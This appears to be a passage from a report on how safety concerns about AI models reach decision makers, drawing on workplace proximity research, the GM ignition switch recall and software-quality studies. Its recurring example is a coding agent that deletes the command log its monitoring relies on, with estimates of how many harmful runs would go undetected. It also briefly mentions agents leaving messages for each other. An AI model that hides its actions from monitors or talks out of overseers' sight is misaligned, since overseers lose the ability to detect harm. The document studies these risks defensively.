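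A map can still reveal gaps that nobody has noticed. One branch manager learned from his map that the staff had split into two groups who rarely met, because one worked weekdays and the other worked Saturdays and quiet hours. An AI company could check whether its weekend on-call staff are cut off in the same way.

Surveys can get closer to what people pass on, for example by asking each evaluator which model behaviour last worried her, whom she told, and what happened next. But people forget, and the most isolated staff may not reply. In Burt's survey, managers in closed networks were much less likely to offer an idea. Part of that result probably comes from the method, because managers who skipped the survey named no contacts and so looked more cut off than they were.

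Metadata covers people who would never fill in a survey, and that can frighten them. Neither Burt nor Kleinbaum and colleagues tested whether measurement makes staff less candid, but it could. If an evaluator writes to a member of the board's safety committee for the first time, the record shows a new tie even if nobody reads the message. Even if her name is encrypted, her office and salary band may identify her in a team of six. If she expects her managers to see the map, she may phone instead or say nothing, and the map will look the same either way.

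The BigCo researchers collected records of messages that people had already sent, which gave staff less reason to change their behaviour than permanent monitoring would. Privacy laws in Europe and Asia limited the study to the company's American offices. An AI company with researchers in London or Zurich could face similar limits, and its map might omit the long-distance ties the company most needs to check.

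Surveys carry their own risk, because a list of the people staff trust with their worries would help anyone who wanted to suppress those worries. Krackhardt and Hanson advise managers to promise not to use the answers against anyone, and to keep the answers from respondents' immediate colleagues. They found that staff generally don't mind senior managers seeing the results if the survey doesn't mention those managers. But a map of how concerns reach a release decision has to include senior managers, so it would be safer for an outside researcher to hold the answers and give the company only totals for each pair of teams.

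The two methods work best in sequence. A single analysis of past metadata, with totals by team, can identify teams that need each other's information but rarely write to each other. The data should exclude all contacts with lawyers, the board and confidential reporting channels. The outside researcher can then interview people in those teams about particular concerns and what happened to each one. Interviews still depend on what people are willing to say, so the company also needs to test directly whether concerns reach decision makers.

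## Deciding where people work: shared offices, several sites and remote work

If a map of ties shows that the evaluators and the safeguards engineers hardly ever talk, one fairly direct response is to change where they work. A company can put everyone in one office, spread them over several sites, let them split the week between office and home (hybrid work), or let them work entirely from home. Most researchers who have compared these arrangements counted emails, calls, comments or conversations.

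### How quickly contact falls with distance

Thomas Allen, a management researcher at MIT, asked staff in research and development organizations whom they communicated with for work. In a 1977 book, he reported that people who sat close together were the most likely to communicate, and that the likelihood dropped steeply over the first few tens of metres before levelling off. Two people 30 metres apart were nearly as unlikely to communicate as two people 250 kilometres apart, according to *Predicting Technical Communication in Product Development Organizations* (Morelli, Eppinger and Gulati, 1995). Allen also found that people in the same part of the organization communicated more with each other.

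Email and chat have spread since Allen plotted his curve, but *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) found that short distances still mattered a great deal to software engineers at a large American online retailer. Colleagues there had to review and comment on important code before an engineer could add it to the live system. The study, last revised in June 2026, covers 174,014 comments on 29,809 changes by 1,055 engineers between August 2019 and December 2020.

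Some teams sat together in one headquarters building, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. The availability of desks near teammates often determined which kind of team an engineer joined. When the pandemic closed the offices, both kinds of team were equally scattered, so the researchers could check how much of the difference in comments between them disappeared.

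Engineers who sat with their whole team had been getting 23.9% more comments per change than engineers on teams split between two buildings. After everyone started working from home, the gap narrowed to 7.1%. Comparing each engineer's comments before and after, the researchers estimated that no longer sitting together reduced feedback by 18.3%, or about 1.5 comments per change. The entire drop was in comments from teammates. Feedback from outside the team showed no such effect, which makes it unlikely that the teams sitting together had been getting more comments because their work needed more review.

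The teams split between two buildings exchanged no more feedback than teams whose members were spread across the country. Their daily meetings lasted only ten to fifteen minutes, so they tended to meet by video rather than walk ten minutes each way. Most teams had an unwritten rule that if one member joined by video, everyone did, so one person in the other building was enough to move the whole meeting to video. Two people in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback if at least one of their teammates was in the other building.

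Sixteen teams went from one building to two when they hired someone new, usually because there was no free desk nearby. Feedback between the original members, who still sat together, then fell by about 1.7 comments per change relative to teams whose new member sat with them. This estimate is rough because it is based on so few teams.

These engineers had the same manager and worked on the same projects, but the evaluator who found the deleted logs needs to reach somebody on another team. The retailer's data can't show whether seating two teams side by side would get them to talk to each other. The office closures at Microsoft and MIT provide better evidence on that.

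### What happened when everyone went home

In March 2020 Microsoft told its American staff to work from home. Any change in their behaviour afterwards could have come from remote work, or from closed schools, lockdowns and stress. In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues separated the effect of remote work from the rest by using the employees, about 18%, who had already been working from home. The pandemic disrupted these people's lives too, but their place of work didn't change. The researchers treated the change in their behaviour as the effect of the pandemic and subtracted it from the change among people who had just left the office.

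In an invented example, office staff spend 40% of their collaboration time with other groups before they start working from home in March and 28% afterwards, a drop of 12 points. Staff who already worked from home go from 40% to 38%. Subtracting that 2-point drop leaves 10 points, a quarter of the original level, as the effect of remote work.

People who had always worked from home also saw their colleagues leave the office, which complicated the real calculation. Holtz (2021), in *The Effects of Remote Work on Collaboration*, explains that the researchers therefore estimated both the effect of working from home and the effect of having colleagues who do. On many measures, the colleagues' location mattered as much as the employee's own. An evaluator who comes into the office every day may lose touch with the safeguards team because its members stay at home.

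The data covered 61,182 employees from December 2019 to June 2020. Remote work reduced the share of collaboration time that people spent with other groups by about 25%. People working remotely built more ties within their own groups and were slower to add new collaborators and to drop old ones. They relied more on email and instant messages, and their time in meetings and calls fell by 5%, although they made more unscheduled calls.

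If a concern's chance of crossing between teams fell by the same 25%, it would drop from 30% to 22.5% in the earlier invented example, and the share of concerns passing all five stages would drop from about 20% to 15%. Nobody has shown that the sharing of concerns between teams falls in proportion to collaboration time. It might fall faster, because people probably give up casual questions before scheduled work.

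The method assumes that the pandemic affected both groups alike. Staff who already had a desk and a routine at home may have coped better, and if so, some of the apparent effect of remote work came from the shock of a sudden move. The data also had no message content, according to *When everyone works remotely, communication and collaboration suffer, study finds*, a 2021 news release from the University of California, Berkeley, so the researchers couldn't tell which kinds of conversation people had dropped. They also left out some senior leaders and the teams that routinely handled particularly sensitive data. At an AI company, those exclusions could cover the decision makers and many of the safety evaluators.

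Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of co-location on human communication networks*, followed email between 2,834 faculty members and postdoctoral researchers at MIT for 18 months from December 2019. They focused mainly on weak ties, which they defined as ties between two people with no other contact in common. Priya and Tom, in the earlier example, have a weak tie in this sense.

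When MIT halted research on campus on 23 March 2020, the number of weak ties fell by 6.2%, and the number of new ones formed each weekday fell by 38.7%. The researchers estimated that the network had lost roughly 5,000 weak ties by July 2021, a little under two per person. Their long-run estimate for new weak ties alone was too uncertain to show a loss.

The drop in new ties occurred mainly between people in different labs within 150 metres of each other. New ties between people further apart did not change significantly, presumably because they had rarely bumped into each other before. Members of the same lab formed more new weak ties by email, perhaps because they had started writing the questions they used to ask in person.

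The closure did not significantly change the total number of email connections between MIT's research units. An AI company that checked only how much its teams wrote to each other could therefore miss the same problem. It would also need to check whether people were still meeting anyone new.

MIT reopened its campus in September 2021, but many labs had people in at most three days a week. Weak ties increased more than the researchers expected based on the previous year, and a larger share of new ones formed between neighbours in different labs. The total number of new ties was still no higher than predicted. The researchers' computer model suggests that a full return would restore all the weak ties, but they built it assuming that being near people creates ties, so this is not independent evidence.

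### Reasons to doubt that a shared office is enough

Carlo Ratti, one of the MIT researchers, told MIT News that companies could turn floor plans designed for individual work into "more open, dynamic spaces" where different groups meet (*Analysis of email traffic suggests remote work may stifle innovation*). That may work for cafeterias and events, but there is evidence that removing walls where people do their daily work makes them talk less.

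*The impact of the 'open' workspace on human collaboration* (Bernstein and Turban, 2018) studied two multinational companies that replaced cubicles at their headquarters with open rooms. At one, 52 employees wore sensors for 15 working days before the change and for another 15 about three months later. The sensors recorded a conversation when two wearers faced each other within 10 metres and spoke in turn. Time in conversation fell by 72%, from about 5.8 hours per person per day to 1.7. The participants sent each other 56% more emails and 67% more instant messages.

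At the other company, the researchers followed 100 employees for eight weeks before the change and eight weeks after it. Face-to-face time fell by about 70%, and email between them rose by between 22% and 50%, depending on the statistical model.

The figure of 5.8 hours of conversation a day seems high, and the sensors may have picked up people who were facing each other but talking to someone else. But taking down walls should have made such errors more common, so they don't easily explain the fall. More seriously, neither company kept a similar floor unchanged for comparison, and fewer than half the employees on each floor took part. Some other change at the same time could have caused the fall, though it would have had to happen at both companies.

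These results are compatible with Allen's because the redesign changed how visible people were but not how close they sat. Desks at the second company were about two metres apart both before and after. Bernstein and Turban think people wrote to each other instead of talking because they had lost privacy. An employee who can see that a colleague is at their desk may still send an email to avoid talking in front of a roomful of people. Bernstein and Turban didn't test this explanation directly, but if it is right, it should apply especially to someone who wants to say that a launch looks unsafe.

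They also found that changes in face-to-face contact did not predict changes in email contact. This makes the MIT results harder to interpret, because researchers who stopped emailing a colleague may have been calling them instead.

Working far apart doesn't always harm the product. Bird, Devanbu and colleagues (2009), in *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, examined more than 3,000 program files from Microsoft's Windows Vista, whose developers worked in 59 buildings on three continents. Files with developers in several places had about 9% more failures in the six months after release, but they also tended to have more developers. After the researchers adjusted for the number of developers, the difference nearly vanished. For instance, files whose developers worked on different campuses had only about 6% more failures than files from a single building.

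That adjustment may hide some of the harm from distance, if spreading the work over several sites required extra developers. Microsoft had also done a lot to keep its sites connected. Experienced staff moved from the head office near Seattle to Hyderabad for the early phases, engineers at several sites often had the same direct manager, and the sites took turns to stay late or start early for status calls. Everybody used the same tools, and one developer was clearly in charge of each piece of code. The researchers suspect these practices helped but couldn't show that they did.

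Vista is also an easier case than the deleted logs, because a crash is easy to notice and Microsoft's engineers knew whose code had crashed. Everyone else could miss what the evaluator found, and she doesn't know who needs to hear it. The Vista result is still a good reason not to treat a second site as a safety problem in itself. The researchers found that an earlier measure of how widely a file's developers were spread across the organization predicted failures much better than geography did, which suggests that team boundaries may matter more than the distance between offices.

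The best-designed study of hybrid work is also favourable. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a six-month randomized trial with 1,612 employees of a Chinese technology company in 2021 and 2022. Because the employees allowed to work partly from home were chosen at random, the two groups should have been alike in other respects. Hybrid work raised job satisfaction, cut resignations by a third and did not harm performance.

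Performance and resignation figures don't measure whether a concern passed from one team to another. But a strict attendance rule that drove out a broker between teams, such as Priya, would do more damage than letting her work from home on Fridays.

Proximity can also slow work down. When the online retailer began asking for three office days a week, engineers whose whole team was assigned to the same office introduced fewer bugs than engineers on scattered teams, but they completed 11.7% fewer changes a month. Experienced engineers accounted for the lost output, probably because they spent time helping others. In the week before a launch, their managers will be tempted to let them work undisturbed, but that is when the evaluator most needs someone to tell her what the logs are for.

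### Talking and writing about a worry

None of these researchers measured whether people report bad news, and the closest evidence is about how often they ask questions. While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their teams asked 48.4% more follow-up questions about their code than engineers whose teams were split between two buildings. The difference vanished when the offices closed. Women who no longer sat near their teammates got comments from 14.7% fewer people per code change, while the drop for men was negligible. Emanuel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that women became more reluctant to ask for help when working remotely.

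A concern about a model often starts as a question too. An evaluator might ask the person at the next desk, "Does this look like hiding to you?" If distance discourages such questions, it probably also discourages people from voicing some tentative worries, and may silence newcomers and women more than others. But this is weak evidence about speaking up, because code review was compulsory at the retailer and asking for help with one's own work is much less risky than telling a manager that a launch should wait. A direct test would follow the same employees through a change in where they work and compare the problems they noticed with the problems they told someone about.

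In the meantime, a company has to reason from how each channel works. In a private conversation, the evaluator can try out an idea, see whether her colleague understands it, and drop it if the colleague has an innocent explanation. Yang and colleagues, drawing on older research, suspect that email and messaging make complicated information harder to convey. A message like "Three runs in 200, and it may be nothing" is complicated because the colleague has to grasp both how uncertain the finding is and why it might still matter.

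But a conversation leaves no record. If the colleague forgets, goes on holiday or decides not to bother anyone, the concern goes no further, and nobody can later show that she raised it. A written message can reach the safeguards team, the training-data team and the author of the release report at once. The next shift can also read it, which matters for weekend alerts like the one at OpenAI in June.

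However, a post in a channel with 300 members shows the writer's name and half-formed guess to people who may later decide on her promotion, and it stays searchable. She may wait until she has 20 runs instead of three, and by then the launch may be over. Or she may soften the message until it no longer worries anybody. The right person may also miss a post in such a large channel.

So it makes sense for an employee with a safety concern to talk to a colleague first and write the concern down soon afterwards. The colleague can help her draft a short note and sign it with her, which spreads the risk. The note should record what she saw, what she doesn't know, and which planned action the concern affects. Nobody appears to have tested this sequence on safety concerns, but it takes little effort.

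It also requires somewhere private to talk. A video call between two people at home may be more private than a conversation at an open-plan desk, so bringing everyone back to the office could make some worries harder to voice. We don't know whether people use video calls to voice these worries.

### What is known about AI companies' offices

AI companies disclose little about where their safety staff sit. In job advertisements in 2025, OpenAI commonly asked staff to work in the office three days a week, while Anthropic asked them to spend at least a quarter of their time there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all employ people in the San Francisco area and in London. Ordinary working days in the two places hardly overlap, because 9 a.m. in San Francisco is 5 p.m. in London. An evaluator in London who notices something in the morning will wait most of the day for an answer from California.

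Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that year that the company ran almost entirely on Slack, a workplace chat service, and that he had received only about ten emails in his time there. He also described several Slack workspaces with different permissions. This is one engineer's experience, and practices may have changed since. If it is typical, OpenAI employees raise most of their written concerns in chat messages, and which colleagues can see a message depends on where the author posts it and who has access.

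Heavy use of Slack can partly make up for distance. An evaluator can search for "logs" and discover that another team relies on them, provided she has access to that team's channel and thinks to look. But at the retailer, people who lost face-to-face contact with their teammates also wrote to them less, so a company can't assume that people who no longer meet will talk on Slack instead.

### Choosing an arrangement

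A company deciding where people work should start by identifying which pairs of people need to talk to each other. The release of a coding agent may depend on the evaluators talking to the safeguards engineers, but hardly at all on whether either group sits near the sales staff. Morelli and colleagues tried to predict which people would communicate at a manufacturer of electrical connectors. At the start of a project, they interviewed about 25 members of a development team to learn what information each task would require, then used weekly questionnaires to record who actually communicated. The interviews predicted 81% of the contacts that people needed to coordinate their work.

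However, frequent contacts were easier to predict than occasional ones. A seating plan based on known tasks will therefore tend to miss the engineer an evaluator needs once a year, who may be the one who knows about the logs. Keeping a few desks free near the evaluators helps, because people from other teams can then spend a week or two there before a release.

For hybrid work, whether people come in on the same days matters more than how many days they come in. If two people each pick three of the five working days at random, they will overlap on 1.8 days a week on average. With six people, all will be in on only about 5% of days, or about once a month. If they all came in on the same three days, they would be together three times a week.

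Actual attendance can also fall well short of the rule. The retailer's engineers came in 0.6 days a week on average when it asked for two, and 1.9 when it asked for three. Even then, an engineer whose teammates were all assigned to the same office was near only about 27% of them on a typical day.

The suggestions below follow from the evidence on contact. Nobody has tested them on safety concerns.

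| Arrangement | When it is a reasonable choice | What to add | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office | The teams that need each other can sit within a minute's walk | Rooms with doors close to the desks | People send messages to colleagues they can see, and go outside to discuss a launch |
| Several sites | Each site can do a complete job with few daily questions for the others | Long visits, shared tools, and status calls at hours that rotate between sites | Questions pile up for the weekly call |
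| Hybrid | The teams will agree on the same days | Common days, with cross-team meetings in person | Attendance looks good, but the two teams are rarely in together |
| Fully remote | Most staff are experienced and already know the other teams | Regular one-to-one calls across teams, and gatherings for new staff | People who joined in the past year know only their own team |

A company with staff in London and San Francisco will have to combine several of these arrangements. It could keep the evaluators and safeguards engineers for one model at the same site, even if the people working on another model are elsewhere. If that's impossible, it should at least avoid placing a single evaluator away from the rest of the team. The retailer's data suggest that one distant member can weaken contact among everyone else, and the lone evaluator will miss whatever the others say before and after video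 calls.

Some signs of trouble can appear under any working arrangement. An evaluator may keep taking her questions to the same two people, or the safeguards team may first learn of a problem from the release report. Colleagues at the smaller site may raise worries only during visits, which suggests they have been waiting to talk in person.

Before moving anybody, the company should take a few recent concerns that stalled before reaching decision makers and check whether the people involved could easily have talked. If the evaluator had lunch with the safeguards engineers every week and still didn't learn that they relied on the logs, moving desks is unlikely to help. The teams may have had no reason to compare plans, or she may not have been allowed to see the engineers' plans.

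## Connecting teams that each hold part of the evidence

Two teams can eat lunch together every day and never discuss a danger because neither has seen enough of it to worry. Suppose five teams each write down what they know about the danger and rate how serious it is a week before a coding agent launches.

| Team | What it knows | Its rating and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, which trains the model on large amounts of text and code | The data includes many programs that delete their own temporary files and logs | Minor: normal programming practice |
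| Post-training | Graders gave higher marks to runs that left a tidy workspace | Minor: customers like tidiness |
| Evaluation | The agent deleted its command log in 3 of 200 runs | Minor: it finished the tasks |
| Safeguards and security | Monitoring reads the log after each run, and a missing log sets off no alarm | Minor: logs should rarely go missing |
| Product | Customers will give the agent their passwords and leave it running overnight | Minor: they asked for this |

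Each rating is reasonable given what that team knows, and a manager who collects all five will see no reason to delay the launch. But together the ratings describe an agent that works unattended with customers' passwords and sometimes destroys the only record anyone checks.

How serious this is depends on whether the agent deletes its log more often when it has done something harmful, which no team has measured. Suppose customers start a million runs a day, 1,000 of them are harmful, and monitoring catches 90% of the harmful runs whose logs it can read. The safeguards team therefore expects to miss 100. If the agent is only tidying up, and deletes the log in 1.5% of runs of every kind, monitoring will miss about 114. If the agent deletes the log in 80% of harmful runs, only 200 of those runs will have readable logs, and monitoring will miss 820. The evaluator would probably see about three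 deletions in 200 runs in either case, because harmful runs are so rare.

Collecting severity ratings won't reveal this. It may help to ask each team what would have to be true elsewhere in the company for its finding to be serious. The evaluator could answer, "If somebody relies on these logs", and the safeguards engineer, "If the agent could remove the logs itself." Anyone who read both answers would see the problem. Nobody appears to have tested this question in an AI company, but it would have suited the General Motors case, the best-documented example of scattered evidence.

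### The General Motors ignition switch

GM fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. The specification called for at least 15 newton-centimetres of turning force, but in February 2002 an engineer at the supplier reported a force as low as 9.5, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could move the key from Run to Accessory, which stalled the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM linked at least 13 deaths to the switch.

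General Motors' board hired Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. He presented his findings in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) and summarized them for the Senate that July in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*.

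The engineers who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 knew that the key slipped, but not that this disabled the airbags, a consequence of how their own company had designed the car. They therefore treated the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience", which the report describes as "something annoying but not particularly problematic" (quoted in GM Authority, 2014).

Because of that label, GM treated the fault as a possible design change to be weighed against its cost. CPIT and VAPIR, two committees that reviewed changes to cars already in production, considered it in early 2005. GM had staffed VAPIR with engineers from different vehicle systems so that someone would recognize when a problem in one part affected another. A presentation to VAPIR on 1 March 2005 listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. Engineers in various committees continued to debate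 whether any of the fixes was worth the money.

GM did bring people from different systems together, but they still missed the connection. One likely reason is that the problem was described to them as a stall. GM's notice to dealers that February also called it a stall and advised customers to take unessential items off their key chains. If somebody had asked the committee what else stops working when the key leaves Run, an engineer who knew that system might have quickly pointed out that the airbags do.

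Nobody was responsible for fixing the problem either. Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" (quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014) and that he couldn't establish who the actual decision maker was. Staff called it the "GM nod" when everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and left with no intention of carrying it out, and the "GM salute" when people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that the job was someone else's.

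In 2006 the engineer who had originally approved the weak switch authorized a stronger one but kept the same part number. Investigators later noticed that airbags failed far more often in cars from before the 2008 model year, but they couldn't understand why because the records listed the same switch for all the cars. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that engineers in other departments had been copied on emails about the changed part but apparently hadn't absorbed them. When safety engineers asked the engineer who had approved the change, he told them he had never changed the switch.

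GM staff began to notice a pattern of airbag failures in 2007. People outside the company connected the failures to the ignition switch that year. According to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, GM had outside crash findings on file that its investigators did not read until 2013. GM staff knew by 2011 that the switch might be to blame. In 2013, an expert working for a victim's family took apart an old switch and a new one and compared them. GM took another ten months to begin the recall.

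The news took nearly as long to reach the top. Mary Barra ran product development from 2011 and became chief executive in January 2014. In June 2014 she testified to Congress that she had learned in December 2013 that staff were studying a problem with the Cobalt, and on 31 January 2014 that it involved the ignition switch (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, transcript, 2016). GM issued the first recall notice a week later. In 2012 GM had brought in an executive to work on the airbag problem. He reported directly to Barra for part of the time, but she said he never told her about it.

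### Doubts about the official account

Valukas argues that the committees haggled over cost because they didn't realize they were dealing with a safety defect. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, rejected this explanation in a letter to him, calling the report "a corporate defense against criminal charges". It pointed to documents showing that GM's senior recall committees had treated stalling as a safety defect in May 2004. If so, the engineers didn't need to know about the airbags to recognize the danger, because a car that loses its engine, steering assistance and brake assistance in traffic is already unsafe.

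In October 2005, a GM employee hit a pothole at 45 miles an hour in a Chevrolet Impala. The engine cut out, and another car swerved around her. "I think this is a serious safety problem," she wrote to colleagues, adding, "I am thinking big recall." GM recalled that model in June 2014, two days before a congressional hearing.

Her email concerned a different car, but it shows that someone could see the danger without combining evidence from several departments. Labelling the problem a matter of customer convenience may have suited the company, because it let the committees reject a fix as too expensive. Valukas found no evidence that anyone had knowingly withheld safety information about the Cobalt. But he chaired a law firm that regularly worked for GM, and a search for deliberate concealment could easily miss people who preferred not to ask.

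Scattered evidence explains the first few years better than the last few. In 2005, the people discussing the stalls didn't know a fact that others in the company knew. By 2011, staff had most of the facts together but still let the investigation drift, so better connections between departments would not have been enough without someone responsible for finishing the investigation.

### Measuring the gaps between teams

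GM is a single case that investigators chose because it went wrong. Two statistical studies compared many parts of one product, including those that worked, to test whether the parts with more divided teams had more faults.

The first study covers Windows Vista, where developers' locations had turned out to matter little. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili calculated eight organizational measures for each of Vista's 3,404 program files. One is the level of the lowest-ranking manager whose staff made at least three-quarters of the edits to a file. The more senior that manager is, the more scattered the work and the less clear it is which team owns the file. Another is the number of large divisions that each made more than a tenth of the edits.

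The researchers used two-thirds of the files to build a formula for predicting which ones would fail unusually often in the six months after release, then tested it on the remaining third. They repeated this with 50 random splits. On average, 87% of the files the formula marked as failure-prone really were, and it found 84% of all failure-prone files.

They also compared the formula with five based on ordinary engineering measures, this time across the whole system. The organizational formula was correct for 86% of the files it marked as failure-prone, and it found 84% of all failure-prone files. A formula based on how much the code had changed was correct for 79% and found 80%. One based on how thoroughly testers had exercised the code was correct for 84% but found only 54%. Even the number of bugs found before release predicted failures less well than the organizational measures.

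This doesn't show that scattered teams caused the failures. Two of the eight measures count the engineers who worked on a file and the edits they made. Managers send more engineers to code that already has problems, so those problems could produce both the high scores and the failures. The researchers also tested all eight measures together, so their comparison can't show how much the measures of divided ownership contributed.

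The second study comes closer to the GM problem because it compared the connections between parts of a car with the contacts between the engineers who designed them. Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani worked with a major carmaker for *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality* (2010). They wanted to use email and phone records to see who talked to whom, but the company considered that too intrusive, according to Reliable Plant. They instead used engineering change orders, which record each step in designing the car's parts, to see which engineers had worked on which systems and with whom.

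The researchers then calculated a "coordination deficit" for each subsystem, which is larger when its links to the rest of the car exceed the contact between the engineers responsible. For example, the deficit increases if the ignition switch affects the airbags but the two groups of engineers never deal with each other. The researchers compared the deficits with warranty repairs for the 2005 model year, then repeated the analysis for 2006 with 3,159 observations.

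Subsystems with larger deficits had more repairs in both years. In the 2006 data, the average subsystem had 4.54 warranty incidents on the study's scale. Based on the estimated coefficient of 2.44, a subsystem with a deficit one standard deviation (0.068) larger had about 0.17 more incidents, or roughly 4%. The difference between the smallest and largest deficits in the data corresponds to about 16% more incidents. These estimates control for the previous year's repairs, the number of parts and engineers, and the share of new parts, among other things. If the same deficits also caused the previous year's repairs, the true effect is larger.

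But subsystems with more links to the rest of the car also tended to have larger deficits, and the estimate doesn't adjust for that. The number of links may affect how often a subsystem breaks, regardless of how much its designers talk. Change orders are also an awkward measure of contact, because engineers write more of them when something is going wrong. To show that the deficits cause faults, a company would have to close some of them, ideally chosen at random, and compare the results with those it left open.

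Hopp told Reliable Plant that inadequate communication accounts for about a fifth of design problems. Managers had told him that design causes about 40% of all quality problems, so communication would account for about 8% of the total. That is worth fixing, but many faults would remain however much contact teams had.

The most useful finding for an AI company may be that subsystems of moderate complexity had the largest deficits. Hopp said this was because everyone pays attention to the hard ones and the simple ones need little coordination. A model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon is like a hard subsystem because several teams already meet about it. A log file that one team's agent writes and another team's monitor reads is easier to overlook.

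An AI company could make the same comparison with records it already has. Its code shows which monitoring tools read which files, and its code reviews show which engineers work with each other. If a tool relies on another team's output and neither team has reviewed the other's work in six months, someone should arrange for the two teams to talk.

### Secrecy inside AI companies

In an AI company, the two teams may not be allowed to have that conversation. OpenAI has restricted some projects to staff with specific clearance, a practice called "information tenting", according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. While the company was developing its o1 model, employees could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The *Financial Times* relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal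 security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* says the practice frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reported that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. The breach gave OpenAI a reason to be careful, because an intruder with one stolen password can learn more when colleagues talk openly in writing.

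No published evidence shows that tenting has stopped a safety concern, but it plausibly could. Tenting requires someone to decide in advance who needs to know about a project. If a danger becomes apparent only when two teams combine what they know, nobody can reliably make that decision beforehand. At GM, for example, managers would probably not have given an airbag engineer clearance to see a complaint about key rings. An evaluator without clearance also can't search for a plan she doesn't know exists, and if she isn't sure which colleagues have clearance, it is safest for her career not to ask anyone.

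A company can restrict access to projects and still share some safety information between teams. It can give at least two safety reviewers access to every restricted project, so that someone can compare the projects. It can also let staff describe a behaviour without naming the model or the training method. A note such as "An agent under test deletes its command log" gives the safeguards team the information it needs and gives a competitor almost nothing. An attacker might find such notes useful, though, so the company should limit who can read them and record who does.

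### Choosing a remedy

Companies have five common ways to connect teams that hold different evidence. The drawbacks and failures below are partly judgement, since nobody has compared how well the five convey safety concerns.

| Remedy | When it helps most | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison staff, who attend both teams' meetings | Two teams need each other every week | Part of an experienced person's time | The liaison becomes the only link, or doesn't understand one side's work |
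| Rotation, in which people work in another team for a while | Staff don't know what others rely on | Lost output during each stay | Teams send whomever they can spare, and the knowledge goes out of date |
| A shared incident log | Nobody can tell in advance who needs to hear | Writing time, and a tempting target for thieves | People add entries that nobody reads |
| Joint reviews | A decision is near and several teams hold evidence | Many people's hours | Everyone nods |
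| One named owner for each concern | A problem could drift between teams | The owner's time, and some authority over others' time | The owner closes the concern to shorten the list |

GM already had rough versions of two of these measures. Its files and databases held the evidence, and VAPIR was a joint review. Neither worked, probably because nobody had the job of following one problem from the first complaint to an answer. An AI company that can adopt only one new measure should therefore start by naming an owner for each problem. A named owner might have helped OpenAI in May 2026, when a team saw agents leaving messages for each other and nobody, as far as is known, was responsible for finding out what that meant.

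The owner needs to know who can stop a launch, but doesn't need that power. For the log concern, the owner would describe what happened in plain words without assigning a category, list the teams whose work might be affected, and get a written answer from each. A team could simply answer "We don't use those logs," but the owner shouldn't count silence as an answer. If the owner then closes the concern, the evaluator should be able to see the reason and reopen it.

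The owner should also inspect the actual part, model or safeguard rather than rely on its label or people's memory of it. At GM, investigators trusted a part number and one engineer's memory, and both misled them for years. The same mistake can happen at an AI company if someone retrains a model or edits a safeguard without changing its version number. An evaluator comparing June's results with July's may then think she tested the same model twice.

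A log is the easiest way to reach people the owner wouldn't think of, but it gets crowded. If five teams each add 20 entries a week, there are 4,000 possible pairs of entries from different teams, far too many to compare by hand. Each entry should name the file, tool or system involved, so that one search finds everything about the command log. A language model could look for less obvious matches, preferably a different model from the one the entries are about.

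Joint reviews can then be short, because they need to cover only the matches. A weekly one-hour review with 12 people takes 12 working hours, so the company will want to spend it on questions like the one about the logs rather than status reports from each team.

Liaisons and rotation take longer to show results. A safeguards engineer who has spent two weeks running evaluations will immediately understand what a deleted log means and know whom to call. Four such visits a year take eight weeks, about a sixth of one person's working year. A company that prefers liaisons should appoint two for each pair of teams, or it will recreate the dependence on Priya.

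GM focused on who was responsible for safety. It appointed a vice president for global vehicle safety, gave him a senior lawyer to speed up information sharing, and added 35 safety investigators. DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report* describes how GM also moved recall decisions to the top of the company. By the June hearing, it had announced 44 recalls that year, covering more than 20 million vehicles. This suggests GM had become much more willing to act on what it knew, though it was also under intense public scrutiny. The recalls provide little evidence about whether engineers working on ignition switches had become more likely to talk to those working on airbags.

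## Reducing what is lost as a concern moves up the hierarchy

Upward filtering is the loss, softening or delay of information as it passes from subordinates to superiors. A concern can get lost one step below the decision maker, even after somebody has put the evidence together. At GM, an executive who for a time reported directly to Mary Barra never told her about the airbag problem, by her account.

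A concern can lose important details on its way up the hierarchy even when everyone is honest. Suppose an evaluator writes, "The agent deleted its command log in 3 of 200 runs. We don't know why, and our monitoring reads that log." Her manager has ten findings to report and shortens this to "The agent deletes its log in 1.5% of runs, cause unknown." The head of evaluation has heard that tidying is the likely cause and writes, "Rare log deletion, probably tidying." In the release report, this becomes a "minor logging issue, under investigation", which gives the chief executive no reason to ask about the monitoring.

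### Why people pass on less than they know

Some of the earliest research looked at ambition and trust. In 1962 William Read published a study of 52 pairs of managers at three large industrial companies, each pair a subordinate and their direct superior. Both ranked the problems in the subordinate's job by difficulty, and Read treated disagreement as a sign of inaccurate communication. The more the subordinate wanted promotion, the more the two rankings differed, especially if the subordinate didn't trust the superior. But the rankings could also differ because the superior had been fully informed of a problem and thought it less serious.

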